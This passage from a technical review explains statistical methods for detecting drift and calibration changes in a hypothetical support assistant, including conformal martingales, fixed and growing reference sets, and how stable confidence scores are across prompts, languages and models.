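The shop could combine the two approaches by using the reference period to build a table that translates stated confidence into observed accuracy, so that 0.9 might become 0.8, and then running a one-sided test with a tolerance on the translated values. That monitor would raise an alarm when the model's overconfidence got worse, but not for its usual overconfidence or for improvements. This is probably the most useful design for a support desk, but that is a guess, because these tests have been shown to work on weather, credit and synthetic data, not on an assistant's replies. The tolerance also has to cover errors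 in the table. With 2,000 grades in ten bins, each entry has a standard error of nearly three percentage points. Xie adds that an alarm may mean the old calibration is no longer valid and has to be rebuilt under the new conditions. At 200 grades a week, a new table of the same quality would take the shop ten weeks.

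## Theory and simulation: conformity scores

A conformity score measures how well a new case fits earlier ones. An operator can often compute it without grades, whereas a calibration score needs a grade for every answer. Most papers use the reverse, a nonconformity score, which is larger for more unusual cases. The examples below also use nonconformity scores.

Almost any number can serve as the score if the operator fixes in advance how to compute it. *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales* (Shaer, Bar and colleagues, 2026) mentions an image classifier's confidence, the likelihood of an input under a statistical model of the inputs, and the confidence a language model states in words.

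### Scores without labels and with labels

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability. If the shop's assistant gives 97% to answering and 1% to each of the other three outcome types, the entropy is 0.17. If it gives 25% to each type, the entropy is 1.39. For free text, the shop can average the entropy over the reply's tokens if the supplier releases the probabilities.

The shop can also score a prompt by its distance from earlier ones. An embedding turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The score is the distance from the new prompt to the nearest of several thousand stored prompts. The reference scores have to come from a separate batch of prompts, because each stored prompt is at distance zero from itself. A third possible score is the disagreement among sampled replies, which is one minus their agreement.

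These scores respond to unusual inputs or outputs. A bed frame recall would bring prompts far from the stored ones, and a broken order lookup would probably raise entropy and disagreement. But none of the three scores moves in the return-policy example, where only the correct answers change.

To detect that change, the score has to depend on the correct answer. The usual score is one minus the probability the model gave that answer. Free text has no single correct answer, but the shop can apply the same idea to the grade. With a stated confidence of 0.8, a right answer scores 0.2 and a wrong one scores 0.8. When accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, scores of 0.8 become twice as common.

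A score that uses labels also rises when customers ask harder questions, so a rise doesn't prove that the relation between questions and correct answers has changed. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) looks for changed inputs with a label-free score and for a changed relation with a label-conditioned one. *Testing for concept shift online* (2020) multiplies two measures of evidence, one for a change in the mix of labels and one for a change in what the inputs look like for a given label. In the shop, a faulty batch of chairs would change the mix of labels, because more customers would be entitled to refunds. A new web form that rewrites refund requests would change what the inputs look like.

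Any score discards information. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) proves that only the likelihood ratio between cases after and before the change preserves everything relevant, and that a poorer score delays detection. Nobody knows this ratio beforehand, so the shop might run several scores at once. With four monitors, it can keep the lifetime false alarm rate at 5% by raising each threshold from 20 to 80, but each monitor then takes about 46% longer to detect a change.

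### A conformal p-value by hand

Suppose the shop has 99 reference scores and a new conversation arrives. The conformal p-value is the share of all 100 scores that are more unusual than the new one, with a random number to break ties. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, write it as

$$p = \frac{\#\{i : s_i > s_{\text{new}}\} + u\,\#\{i : s_i = s_{\text{new}}\}}{n+1},$$

where $n$ is the number of reference scores, $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and both counts run over the reference scores and the new score. If four reference scores are higher and none is equal, the new score ties only with itself, so

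$$p = \frac{4 + u}{100}.$$

With $u = 0.3$ the p-value is 0.043. If the new case comes from the same source as the reference cases, each of the 100 ranks is equally likely and $p$ is uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the score.

A single p-value of 0.043 is no reason for an alarm, because about 500 of the shop's 10,000 conversations have a p-value below 0.05 in a normal week. A monitor has to test whether small p-values, or those in any other range, have become more common than expected.

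### From p-values to an alarm

A conformal test martingale is an e-process that bets on these p-values. In a simple version, each p-value multiplies the gambler's wealth by

$$1 + \varepsilon_t\,(p_t - 0.5),$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ lies between −2 and 2 and may depend only on earlier p-values. A negative $\varepsilon_t$ is a bet on unusual cases. With $\varepsilon_t = -1$, a p-value of 0.043 multiplies the wealth by 1.46 and one of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. While the p-values are independent and uniform, the expected wealth after the next bet equals the present wealth, which is what makes the process a martingale. An alarm at 20 therefore has a lifetime false alarm rate of at most 5%.

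Suppose one conversation in ten now concerns a new product and gets a p-value near zero, while the others stay as they were. The average p-value falls from 0.50 to 0.45. With $\varepsilon = -0.5$, the wealth passes 20 after about 235 conversations, or four hours of traffic.

This bet works only if the average p-value changes. A model update might make the assistant more certain about easy questions and less certain about hard ones, so that very low and very high entropies both become more common and the average p-value stays at 0.5. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) simulated changes of this kind, such as a normal distribution whose standard deviation grows from 1 to 1.5. After 1,000 observations, monitors that bet on the average had detected almost none of the changes, while a monitor that bet on the distance from the middle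 rank had detected almost all of them. An operator who monitors entropy should run both bets, because errors can have low entropy, when the model is confident, as well as high entropy.

### Missed answers and moving thresholds

An operator can also use conformal p-values to build prediction sets and monitor their miscoverage rate, which is the share of cases in which the set omits the correct answer. For each possible answer, the operator computes the p-value that the case would have if that answer were correct, then keeps the answers with a p-value above $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the set contains the correct answer in 90% of cases as long as nothing changes. Building the set requires a list of candidate answers, so the method suits the four outcome types better than free text. Miscoverage is a supervised loss, equal to 1 when the set omits the correct answer and 0 otherwise, so the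 methods for tracking a loss apply to it, and it needs the same labels.

Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, adjusts the threshold after every labelled case:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the set missed the correct answer and 0 otherwise. With a target of 0.1 and $\gamma = 0.005$, each miss lowers the threshold by 0.0045, which enlarges later sets, and each hit raises it by 0.0005. Over a long run the miss rate returns to 10% even after a harmful change, so a chart of misses would soon look normal again. The operator should chart $\alpha_t$ instead.

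That chart is noisy. If a change makes misses one and a half times as frequent at every threshold, $\alpha_t$ settles near 0.067 after one to two weeks of the shop's grades. But it also wanders with a standard deviation of about 0.015 when nothing changes, so the fall is only a little over two standard deviations. The update rule doesn't give a false alarm rate for this chart either. The shop would do better to use the chart for diagnosis and base the alarm on the p-values.

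### Contamination

The standard martingale ranks each new case against a pool of earlier cases, then adds it to the pool. This makes the p-values independent, but after a change, the new kind of case fills the pool and comes to look normal. In the most extreme change possible, every new score is higher than all 1,000 old ones. The average p-value is then about 0.05 after 100 new cases, 0.25 after 1,000, and 0.45 after 9,000, which is less than a week of the shop's traffic.

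Early changes are the hardest to detect because the pool holds few normal cases. Podkopaev and Ramdas ran 50 conformal test martingales on a harmful change in the mix of labels. When the change was present from the first observation, the martingales did not grow, because the stream was consistent throughout. When it came early in the deployment, only a small fraction of the martingales detected it, even though it reduced accuracy by more than 10%. Podkopaev and Ramdas also point out that these martingales don't in general distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones.

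Late changes cause the opposite problem, because the gambler has had more time to lose money. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show that the delay of a standard martingale can grow in proportion to the length of the quiet period. They start a new bet at every step instead, so the delay grows only logarithmically. In one simulation, the restarted version detected the latest changes about 350 times faster. That comparison used an aggressive bet that never adapts and typically loses about two thirds of its wealth at each quiet observation, so it shows how badly a fixed bet can perform but is little evidence about a sensible one. Their p-values still come from a growing pool, and their optimality results cover only late changes, after the pool has collected many normal cases.

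### A fixed reference set

Freezing the reference set prevents contamination but causes false alarms. If the 99 reference scores happen to be slightly low, every later score looks slightly high. The gambler learns this and keeps winning, although nothing has changed. Shaer and colleagues show in simulations that this produces excess false alarms, and that the problem is worst when the reference set is small.

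They solve the problem by charging for every bet. If $\hat p_t$ is the share of reference scores at or below the new one, the wealth is multiplied, up to a scaling constant, by

$$1 + \eta_t\,(\hat p_t - 0.5) - |\eta_t|\,\epsilon_n, \qquad \epsilon_n = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Here $\eta_t$ is the size of the bet. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the distribution of the frozen set differs from the true distribution by at most $\epsilon_n$. The gambler profits only if the average rank moves by more than $\epsilon_n$. With $\delta = 0.1$, $\epsilon_n$ is 0.122 for 100 reference scores, 0.055 for 500 and 0.039 for 1,000.

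In the new-product example, the average moved by 0.05. A monitor with 500 reference scores would never reliably detect a shift that small. With 1,000 scores it would need about 4,600 conversations, even with the best fixed bet, and with 4,000 scores about 630. The shop can collect 4,000 label-free scores in three days, so it has no reason to use fewer. Collecting 4,000 graded answers would take 20 weeks.

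Shaer and colleagues tested the method on simulated scores and on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with artificial corruptions such as noise and blur. For the photographs, the score was the entropy of an image classifier's predictions. Detection was faster with a fixed reference set of at least 500 images than with the growing pool. The chance of drawing an unrepresentative reference set weakens the false alarm guarantee. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the overall bound is 14.5%, although the observed rates were far lower.

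Kuang and Xia avoid the charge by working out the exact odds. With 99 reference scores, a new score can fall into any of 100 gaps. The gap that receives the first new score is probably wider than average, so the chance that the second score falls there too is 2/101, against 1/101 for each of the others. In general,

$$P(R_t = j \mid \text{earlier ranks}) = \frac{1 + N_{t-1,j}}{n+t},$$

where $R_t$ is the gap that receives score $t$ and $N_{t-1,j}$ is the number of earlier new scores in gap $j$. A gambler who plays at these odds can't profit from an unlucky reference set, and the false alarm rate is at most $\alpha$ without any extra allowance.

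The gain is largest for small reference sets. On CIFAR-10-C, another set of corrupted images, Kuang and Xia used 30 clean images as the reference. Their monitor reached an 80% detection rate after 23 images, compared with 61 for the growing pool and 3,757 for the method of Shaer and colleagues. With 1,000 simulated reference scores, their monitor needed only 10% to 23% fewer observations than that method. The exact odds are therefore attractive for graded scores, because the shop has few of them.

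No method can fully make up for a small reference set. Kuang and Xia prove that if the scores are normal and their mean shifts by $\mu$ standard deviations, any monitor that works for every distribution detects the shift with probability at most

$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{n}\,|\mu| - \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. For a shift of 0.1 and $\alpha = 0.05$, this limit is 26% with 100 reference scores and 94% with 1,000. It applies however long the monitor runs, because more new data can't tell the operator more about the old distribution.

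### Restarting the bets

A long quiet period makes the fixed-reference monitor slower to detect a later change too, because its bets lose money while nothing changes. Shaer and colleagues limit the loss by setting small bets to zero, but this also slows the reaction to a real change. In *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026), Liu, Prinster and Orabona divide the initial stake among gamblers who start at every possible step. Each gambler holds cash until the start, then splits it between cash, a bet on high ranks and a bet on low ranks. The split is an average of all fixed splits, weighted by how well each would have done since that gambler started. The operator doesn't have to choose bet sizes or cut-offs.

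PITMonitor divides its stake in a similar way, but its shares shrink faster. Liu and colleagues give the gambler who starts at step $s$ the share

$$\pi_s = \frac{\ln 2 \cdot \ln\frac{s+2}{s+1}}{\ln(s+1)\,\ln(s+2)}.$$

A gambler who starts at step 2,500 has to multiply this share by about 4.4 million to reach the alarm threshold of 20, compared with 125 million in PITMonitor. Both factors are attainable because wealth grows exponentially after a clear change, so the delay depends on their logarithms, 15.3 and 18.6.

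Liu and colleagues prove that their expected delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. They also prove that no monitor with a lifetime limit on false alarms can do better in this respect, even if it knows both distributions. Their experiments used the same kinds of simulated scores as Shaer and colleagues, and ImageNet-C with 1,000 reference images. The table gives median delays in cases:

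| Data | Cases before the change | Restarting monitor | Fixed reference with charge | Growing pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, mean jumps by one standard deviation | 0 | 22 | 24 | 31 |
| | 600 | 48 | 73 | 84 |
| | 4,000 | 54 | 216 | 227 |
| Simulated, mean drifts by 1.5 standard deviations per 100 cases | 0 | 65 | 64 | 67 |
| | 4,000 | 88 | 179 | 197 |
| ImageNet-C | 0 | 17 | 67 | 75 |
| | 1,000 | 42 | 84.5 | 78 |
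| | 8,000 | 50.5 | 244.5 | 264 |

The first ImageNet-C row overstates the restarting monitor's advantage, because the other two monitors place no bets during the first 50 images. The advantage also depends on the reference set. With only 100 reference images and 8,000 clean images before the change, the restarting monitor still had the shortest median delay, but it failed to detect 8% of the changes within 2,000 images, while the growing pool detected all of them. By then the growing pool had collected thousands of normal scores, and no charge applies to it.

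These differences hardly matter to the shop for label-free scores, since 245 conversations arrive in about four hours. They do matter for graded answers, because after a quiet period of 4,000 grades, a delay of 216 grades is more than a week and a delay of 54 is about two days. Memory is also a tighter limit for conversations than for grades. The faster of two implementations needed 7.8 gigabytes for 12,000 cases, and Liu and colleagues estimate that a machine with 32 gigabytes can handle about 20,000, which is two weeks of the shop's conversations or almost two years of its grades.

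### WATCH

All these monitors raise an alarm for harmless changes as well as harmful ones. A January sale that brings in first-time buyers would trigger them even if the assistant served these customers perfectly well. WATCH tries to prevent such alarms by giving more weight to the reference cases that resemble the current traffic:

$$p = \sum_{i=1}^{n+1} w_i\left[\mathbf{1}\{s_i > s_{\text{new}}\} + u\,\mathbf{1}\{s_i = s_{\text{new}}\}\right],$$

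where the weights add up to one and the new case is number $n+1$. Each weight is proportional to how much more common that kind of input has become. In practice a classifier estimates the weights by learning to tell new inputs from old ones.

Suppose that first-time buyers make up 20 of the 100 cases in the earlier example, including the new one, and that the sale raises their share of the traffic from 20% to 50%. Each of their cases now has a weight of 2.5, and each of the others has a weight of 0.625. If the new case and the four more unusual ones all come from first-time buyers, the p-value becomes $(10 + 2.5u)/100$. It lies between 0.10 and 0.125 instead of between 0.04 and 0.05, so the case looks less unusual.

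WATCH runs two martingales. The main one uses a score that depends on the labels, and the other uses only the inputs, scoring each by its distance to its nearest neighbours. When the input-only martingale passes a threshold, WATCH starts to adjust the weights. If the main martingale still raises an alarm after that, the inputs have probably shifted too far for reweighting to help. If the main martingale raises an alarm while the input-only one stays low, the relation between inputs and correct answers has probably changed. In the shop, the outdated return policy should produce this pattern.

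Prinster and colleagues tested the adjustment on MEPS, a US survey of medical spending, by changing the mix of respondents after 500 of 3,000 test cases. The model's prediction intervals still contained the true value at least 90% of the time, so the change was harmless by that measure. Averaged over 200 runs, the standard martingale still passed its alarm threshold, but the weighted one didn't. On CIFAR-10 images, the weighted martingale raised no alarm for mild changes in brightness, but did when the corruption was severe and only 30% of the images were clean.

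They also measured how fast the martingales detect a harmful change in the relation between inputs and labels. The comparison was with the methods of Podkopaev and Ramdas, which tracked the miscoverage rate. The datasets were MEPS, Bike Sharing (bicycle rentals) and Superconduct (the critical temperatures of superconductors). The table gives average delays over 200 runs, in labelled cases:

| Dataset | Weighted martingale, lifetime false alarm rate 1% | Tracking misses, lifetime false alarm rate 1% | Weighted martingale with restarts, average run length 20,000 | Tracking misses, average run length 20,000 |
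|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEPS | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike Sharing | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconduct | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

Under the lifetime guarantee, the martingale was more than three times as fast on every dataset. At its rate of grading, the shop takes about four days to collect 116 labels and nearly three weeks to collect 537. Under the average-run-length criterion, the advantage was much smaller, and on Bike Sharing it disappeared. Unweighted martingales were about as fast as weighted ones, so the weights don't speed up detection, though they help avoid needless alarms.

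These results don't show that a conformity score can replace the loss. Both methods used the correct labels. The martingale ranked errors by size, while its competitor recorded only whether the true value fell outside the interval. That extra information probably explains part of the martingale's gain, and a monitor of the average error size might have done as well. The shop's grades are only right or wrong, so the shop would probably gain less.

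Reweighting can also hide a failure the shop would want to know about. If the assistant has always been worse with first-time buyers, a sale that brings in more of them produces more wrong answers, but the weighted martingale doesn't flag the increase, because it is expected given the new mix of customers. A forecaster can widen its prediction intervals in response, but a support assistant gives only one reply, so the customer gets the wrong answer. The shop therefore has to chart its overall error rate as well.

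### Conversations and returning customers

The growing-pool martingale assumes that cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the same cases is equally likely. The fixed-reference methods make the stronger assumption that cases are independent and come from one distribution. WATCH allows some changes over time, but a new case may depend only on which cases came before, not on their order. Prinster and colleagues added this condition in a correction after finding a counterexample to their original theorem.

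Chat logs easily break these assumptions. Suppose the shop scored each message instead of each conversation, and one customer sent 20 messages about a discontinued wardrobe, each with a p-value of about 0.05. With $\varepsilon = -1$, every message multiplies the wealth by 1.45, so nine messages raise it from 1 to more than 20 and this one customer causes an alarm. A message's position in the conversation also matters, because later messages come with more context and follow from the assistant's own replies.

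Using one score per conversation removes this problem but not the dependence caused by returning customers. Exchangeability allows scores to be dependent as long as their order carries no information, which would be the case if repeat visits were scattered at random through the log. But a customer with a missing refund may write three times in one week, producing three unusual scores close together.

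Such clusters can trigger an alarm without any lasting change. Shaer and colleagues ran their monitor on a simulated stream in which each score was 0.7 times the previous one plus random noise. The process that generated the scores never changed, yet the monitors raised alarms, the fixed-reference version soonest. They count this as a success because their test is meant to reject dependent data, but it would be a false alarm for an operator who wants to know whether the assistant has got worse.

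The shop could keep only one conversation per customer per month. This would reduce the dependence but discard many of the repeat contacts that follow a bad answer. Or it could shuffle each week's conversations before computing the p-values, which would break up runs within the week and remove the difference between weekdays and weekends. The shop would then have to wait until the end of the week for the p-values, and clusters that differ from one week to the next would remain.

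The shop can gauge how serious the problem is by replaying old logs. It can run the growing-pool monitor on several months of apparently normal conversations, once in their true order and again on many shuffled copies. With the threshold at 20, no more than about one shuffled copy in 20 should trigger an alarm. If the log in its true order triggers one, the likely cause is dependence between conversations, a seasonal pattern or a real change that went unnoticed. An employee has to read the conversations around the alarm to find out which.

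## Experiments on language models: how stable confidence and unusualness scores are

An alarm rule treats any lasting change in a score as drift, so a useful score has to stay stable while the assistant and its traffic stay the same. In experiments on language models, confidence often changes for other reasons, such as a reworded prompt. Unusualness scores may be only weakly related to whether the answers are right.

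### One answer, several confidences

*Same Answer, Different Confidence* isolates the effect of measurement on token confidence. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered short questions from four datasets, giving 20 model-dataset pairs with 734 to 1,155 questions each. Each model also stated the probability that its answer was right. The experimenters then kept the answer, the stated probability and the grade fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when computing token confidence. One version used the question alone, and another used the full prompt that had produced the answer, including the request for a probability.

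For the same answers, average token confidence was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the full prompt. The difference in ECE between stated and token confidence changed by 0.287 on average, almost as much as the average difference after the bare question, 0.304. In eight of the 20 combinations, which kind of confidence had the lower ECE depended on the text used.

A chart of ECE might still not show this jump. Token confidence was below accuracy in 18 combinations after the bare question and above it in all 20 after the full prompt. Average ECE barely differed between the two cases (0.309 and 0.308) because it doesn't measure the direction of the error. The signed gap between confidence and accuracy would have shown the change.

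The ranking of the answers by token confidence changed too. A right answer had a higher confidence than a wrong one 57% of the time after the bare question and 76% of the time after the full prompt. This percentage is the AUROC, which is 50% for a useless score and 100% for a perfect one. Rescaling the scores can't change their AUROC, so no conversion table would turn the scores from one prompt into those from the other.

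Most of the shift came from the instruction. Moving the marker "Answer:" from the user's message to the start of the reply changed the ECE difference by 0.031 on average, whereas changing the instruction changed it by 0.175. Switching to another estimator of ECE changed it by at most 0.027, so the shop should prioritize its prompt over its choice of bins.

For the furniture shop, an edit to the system prompt is therefore a likely cause of false alarms. The edit changes the text before every reply, so token confidence can jump on release day even if the assistant gives the same answers. Rescoring old replies under the new prompt doesn't fix this, because a model gives an answer more probability under the prompt that produced it. In the experiment, this advantage was 0.187.

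The shift also appeared in four larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters. The experiment covered only short English answers that the models gave without reasoning first, and it included no closed models.

### Which closed models release token probabilities

Many operators can't use token confidence at all. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, lists what the main suppliers release:

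| Models | Release dates | Token probabilities | Alternatives shown per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | August 2024, April 2025 | Yes | Up to 20 |
| o1, GPT-5 | December 2024, August 2025 | No | – |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | December 2025, March 2026 | Only in some configurations | Up to 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | Yes | Up to 20 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | November 2025, February 2026 | No | – |
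| All Claude models | – | No | – |

A team whose monitor used Gemini 2.5 Pro's token probabilities would have lost the score when it upgraded to 3.0.

### Stated confidence under small changes

Hsiao asked ten closed models to judge whether 2,700 texts were faithful to their sources and to state a confidence from 0 to 100. Hsiao also tested a revised prompt with a warning that the model had been overconfident in the past and an instruction to argue both sides before deciding. The table gives the results for four of the newer models. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on faithful texts and its accuracy on unfaithful texts. Calibration error is the expected calibration error (ECE), computed with bins that each hold the same number of judgments.

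| Model | Balanced accuracy, original → revised prompt | Calibration error, original → revised prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 81.3% → 81.9% | 12.7% → 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.9% → 82.0% | 9.1% → 3.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.5% → 82.7% | 10.2% → 8.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.3% → 83.0% | 13.1% → 11.2% |

Accuracy hardly changed, but calibration error fell by two to six points. The warning alone lowered the error by an average of 3.6 points in the newer models, although it contained no information about the texts. If the shop added a line to its system prompt telling the assistant not to sound too sure, its calibration error would probably fall too. These were judging tasks, though, and a support assistant might react more or less strongly.

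It may also matter whether the model rates itself while it answers. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied three families of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on four sets of questions. They found one direction in the models' internal activations that separates high from low accuracy and another that separates high from low stated confidence. When the model only rated its chance of answering correctly, the cosine similarity of the two directions reached +0.26, a weak alignment. When it solved the problem and rated itself in the same reply, the similarity fell as low as −0.63.

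Those two figures come from one model, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, and describe directions inside it, not correlations between stated confidence and grades. Still, they suggest that stated confidence tracks something different when the request for it moves into the main prompt, so the shop should treat the score after such a move as a new one.

Rewording a prompt can also stop a model from giving a readable confidence score. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), the software could read a confidence score in fewer than 5% of Mistral-7B-Instruct's replies to a paraphrased prompt on three of five datasets, and in 0.2% on one of them. If the shop's software silently drops unreadable values, the mean confidence will reflect only the few replies that remain. The shop should chart the share of missing values next to the mean.

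A model's hedging words can't replace a numerical confidence score. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) found that every model it evaluated, including GPT-5.4, used a narrow range of moderate expressions regardless of the mathematical uncertainty.

Changing the model or its settings has a larger effect than most prompt edits. For *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 closed models three times each, with the same request for a confidence. The Brier score was 0.103 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.367 for the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which also did worse than the older Gemini 2.5 models. Five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing with a stated confidence of 25%, which would score 0.1875. Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort (how much it thinks before it answers) from low to standard improved its score from 0.141 to 0.117.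 The absolute scores are a poor guide to performance on a support desk, because a quarter of the questions concern unknowable facts, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

The practical rule is to keep the prompt, the position of the confidence request, the scale, the software that extracts the number, and the model's settings fixed. That is hard if the shop edits its system prompt every month. It could instead send each question and reply to the model in a separate request with a fixed prompt. Edits to the system prompt would then not affect the score, but the score might be less informative. When *Same Answer, Different Confidence* supplied answers for the models to rate, a correct answer received only 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong one, while replacing one accepted form of a correct answer with another changed the confidence by 0.114.

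### Other languages and other questions

Even a frozen measurement becomes less reliable when the traffic changes. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 open models that return a probability for each option in a decision, such as which tool to call or whether a request is harmful. The models answered matching questions in English and 13 other languages. For each model, Du and colleagues chose the lowest confidence threshold at which 95% of the accepted English answers were right, then applied it unchanged to the other languages.

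| Language | Accuracy compared with English, in points | Confidence compared with English, in points | Accuracy of answers above the English threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 90.0% |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 90.6% |
| Arabic | −4.1 | −1.8 | 92.4% |
| Chinese | −2.2 | −1.0 | 93.1% |
| Spanish | −1.8 | −0.9 | 93.4% |
| Average of all 13 | −3.5 | −1.8 | 92.6% |

Confidence fell about half as much as accuracy. The shop's daily chart of mean confidence would therefore show only about half the drop in accuracy if more customers began to write in other languages. The threshold let through twice as many errors in Tamil as in English.

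Setting new thresholds for each language, with 200 graded items per language, brought the accuracy of accepted answers back to 94.7%. But at six grades a week, a language with 3% of the shop's traffic would take eight months to reach 200. The models also had to reject more answers. At 95% accuracy, they accepted 85% of their answers in English and only 60% in Tamil.

Du and colleagues found that having a language model translate an English audit set, as the shop might do, hides much of the problem. They compared human and machine translations of the same questions from two benchmarks, and the models scored higher on the machine translations in all 23 combinations of benchmark and language. On one benchmark, the loss in Tamil was 15.3 points with the human translation and 6.2 points with the machine translation.

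A correction learned on one kind of question can also fail on another. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, tested nine open reasoning models on two sets of maths problems and six of them on three sets of general questions. One of their methods corrects token confidence without grades. It records how often a second reply agrees with the original one at each level of token confidence, then reports that share as the new confidence. The table shows the average ECE when they learned the correction on the same dataset as the test questions and when they learned it on a different one:

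| Confidence score | Maths, same dataset | Maths, different dataset | General questions, same dataset | General questions, different dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token confidence, uncorrected | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.293 | 0.290 |
| Token confidence, corrected | 0.045 | 0.140 | 0.094 | 0.180 |
| Stated confidence | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.401 | 0.398 |
| Agreement among 100 samples | 0.037 | 0.035 | 0.144 | 0.141 |

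The other three scores involve no learning, so their rows barely change. The correction more than halved the error on familiar questions, but across maths datasets it left the confidence worse than with no correction. A table that translates the assistant's stated confidence into observed accuracy carries the same risk, because it may become misleading if a new product line changes the mix of questions, even if the model stays the same. Agreement among samples degraded least, but taking 100 samples for every conversation would require a million extra replies a week.

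Experiments on thresholds give similar results, with some exceptions. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a threshold set on one multiple-choice dataset was so strict on another that two of the models could not answer any questions. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), thresholds for scoring individual claims could be moved between datasets with little loss as long as the scoring method stayed the same. Moving thresholds between scoring methods worked substantially worse overall, although most thresholds for individual claims still worked.

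On new data, a confidence score's ranking of answers often holds up better than its threshold. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) took a score fitted to a model's internal state and applied it to six new datasets without refitting. The score still had a higher AUROC than token probabilities. But even with a threshold chosen on the new data, it could automate only 20.7% of answers at a target accuracy of 95%, compared with at most 0.4% for the other methods.

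A threshold set for one model shouldn't be reused for another either. On the same English questions, mean confidence minus accuracy ranged from −6.4 to +5.7 points across the 25 models in Du and colleagues' study, although 21 of them share two base models. If the supplier releases a new fine-tuned version, the shop needs a new threshold even when the base model is the same.

### Does an unusual prompt predict a bad answer?

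If it did, the shop could raise useful alarms without grades. *PromptShift-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) tested the idea on streams of prompts. Each answer gets a risk score between 0 and 1. The method adjusts a limit after every answer, as in adaptive conformal inference, aiming for 10% of the risk scores to exceed it. Each score above the limit counts as a violation. Prompt drift is the average embedding distance between the new prompt and earlier ones, with more weight on similar prompts.

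In the experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct answered 2,565 exam questions from MMLU, where the risk was one minus the probability the model gave to the right option. GPT-2 continued 4,000 text openings from RealToxicityPrompts, where the risk was a classifier's toxicity rating of the continuation. Opoku and Banahene repeated the toxicity test with Qwen2.5-0.5B and another classifier. They arranged the prompts in blocks by subject area or prompt toxicity, so that the kind of prompt changed at known points.

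On MMLU, violations were 2.4 percentage points more common among the tenth of prompts with the highest drift. With an overall violation rate of 10%, that means about 12% among these prompts and just under 10% among the rest. On RealToxicityPrompts, the violation rate was lower in the highest-drift tenth, by 4.4 points with GPT-2 and 2.7 points with Qwen2.5-0.5B. Drift predicted violations with an AUROC of 0.51 on MMLU and 0.43 and 0.44 in the two toxicity runs, where 0.5 is chance.

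The MMLU result met a success criterion that Opoku and Banahene had set in advance, a difference of at least two points on at least one real dataset. They still conclude that drift measures how much a prompt differs from the earlier ones and is not an alarm for validity. This seems right, because the shop can't know beforehand which sign the difference will have for its own customers.

One reason for the failure is that the embedding groups texts by topic, which is only weakly related to risk. Prompts from the most toxic block received only 1.03 times the weight of other prompts, so average drift rose only from 1.354 to 1.362 when a new block began. The violation rate, however, was higher at the start of a block, at 12.1% in the first 25 steps compared with 9.0% in the next 125. In synthetic streams, where the experimenters made the risk change together with the prompts, the violation rate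 was 4.7 to 7.1 points higher when drift was high.

The test is also hard because the adaptive limit pulls the violation rate back towards 10%, so drift may predict plain errors better than it predicts violations of a moving limit. All three models were very small. The result is a good reason not to treat an unusual prompt as a sign of a bad answer, but another embedding might still work better on support questions.

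### Long conversations

A model's input grows with every turn of a conversation, even if the questions get no harder. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B on 30 dialogues each. In each 100-turn dialogue, a user reports events, such as deliveries to a warehouse, and asks about the current state at every turn. A program computed the exact answers. With the full transcript as input, accuracy started near 0.6 and fell to roughly 0.1 once a dialogue had passed turn 20. When a correct summary of the current state replaced the transcript, accuracy averaged 0.65 to 0.71 from turn 21 onwards.

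Scores that can be computed without grading the answers gave little warning that accuracy was falling. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 0.61 in the first five turns to 0.08 in the last 20, while the similarity of its repeated replies rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Agreement among the repeated answers fell only from 0.79 to 0.64, mostly after accuracy had collapsed. The model had probably settled on a wrong state and kept repeating it. Agreement was the best-calibrated score in Zollo and colleagues' table, but it does little to reveal an error that every sample shares.

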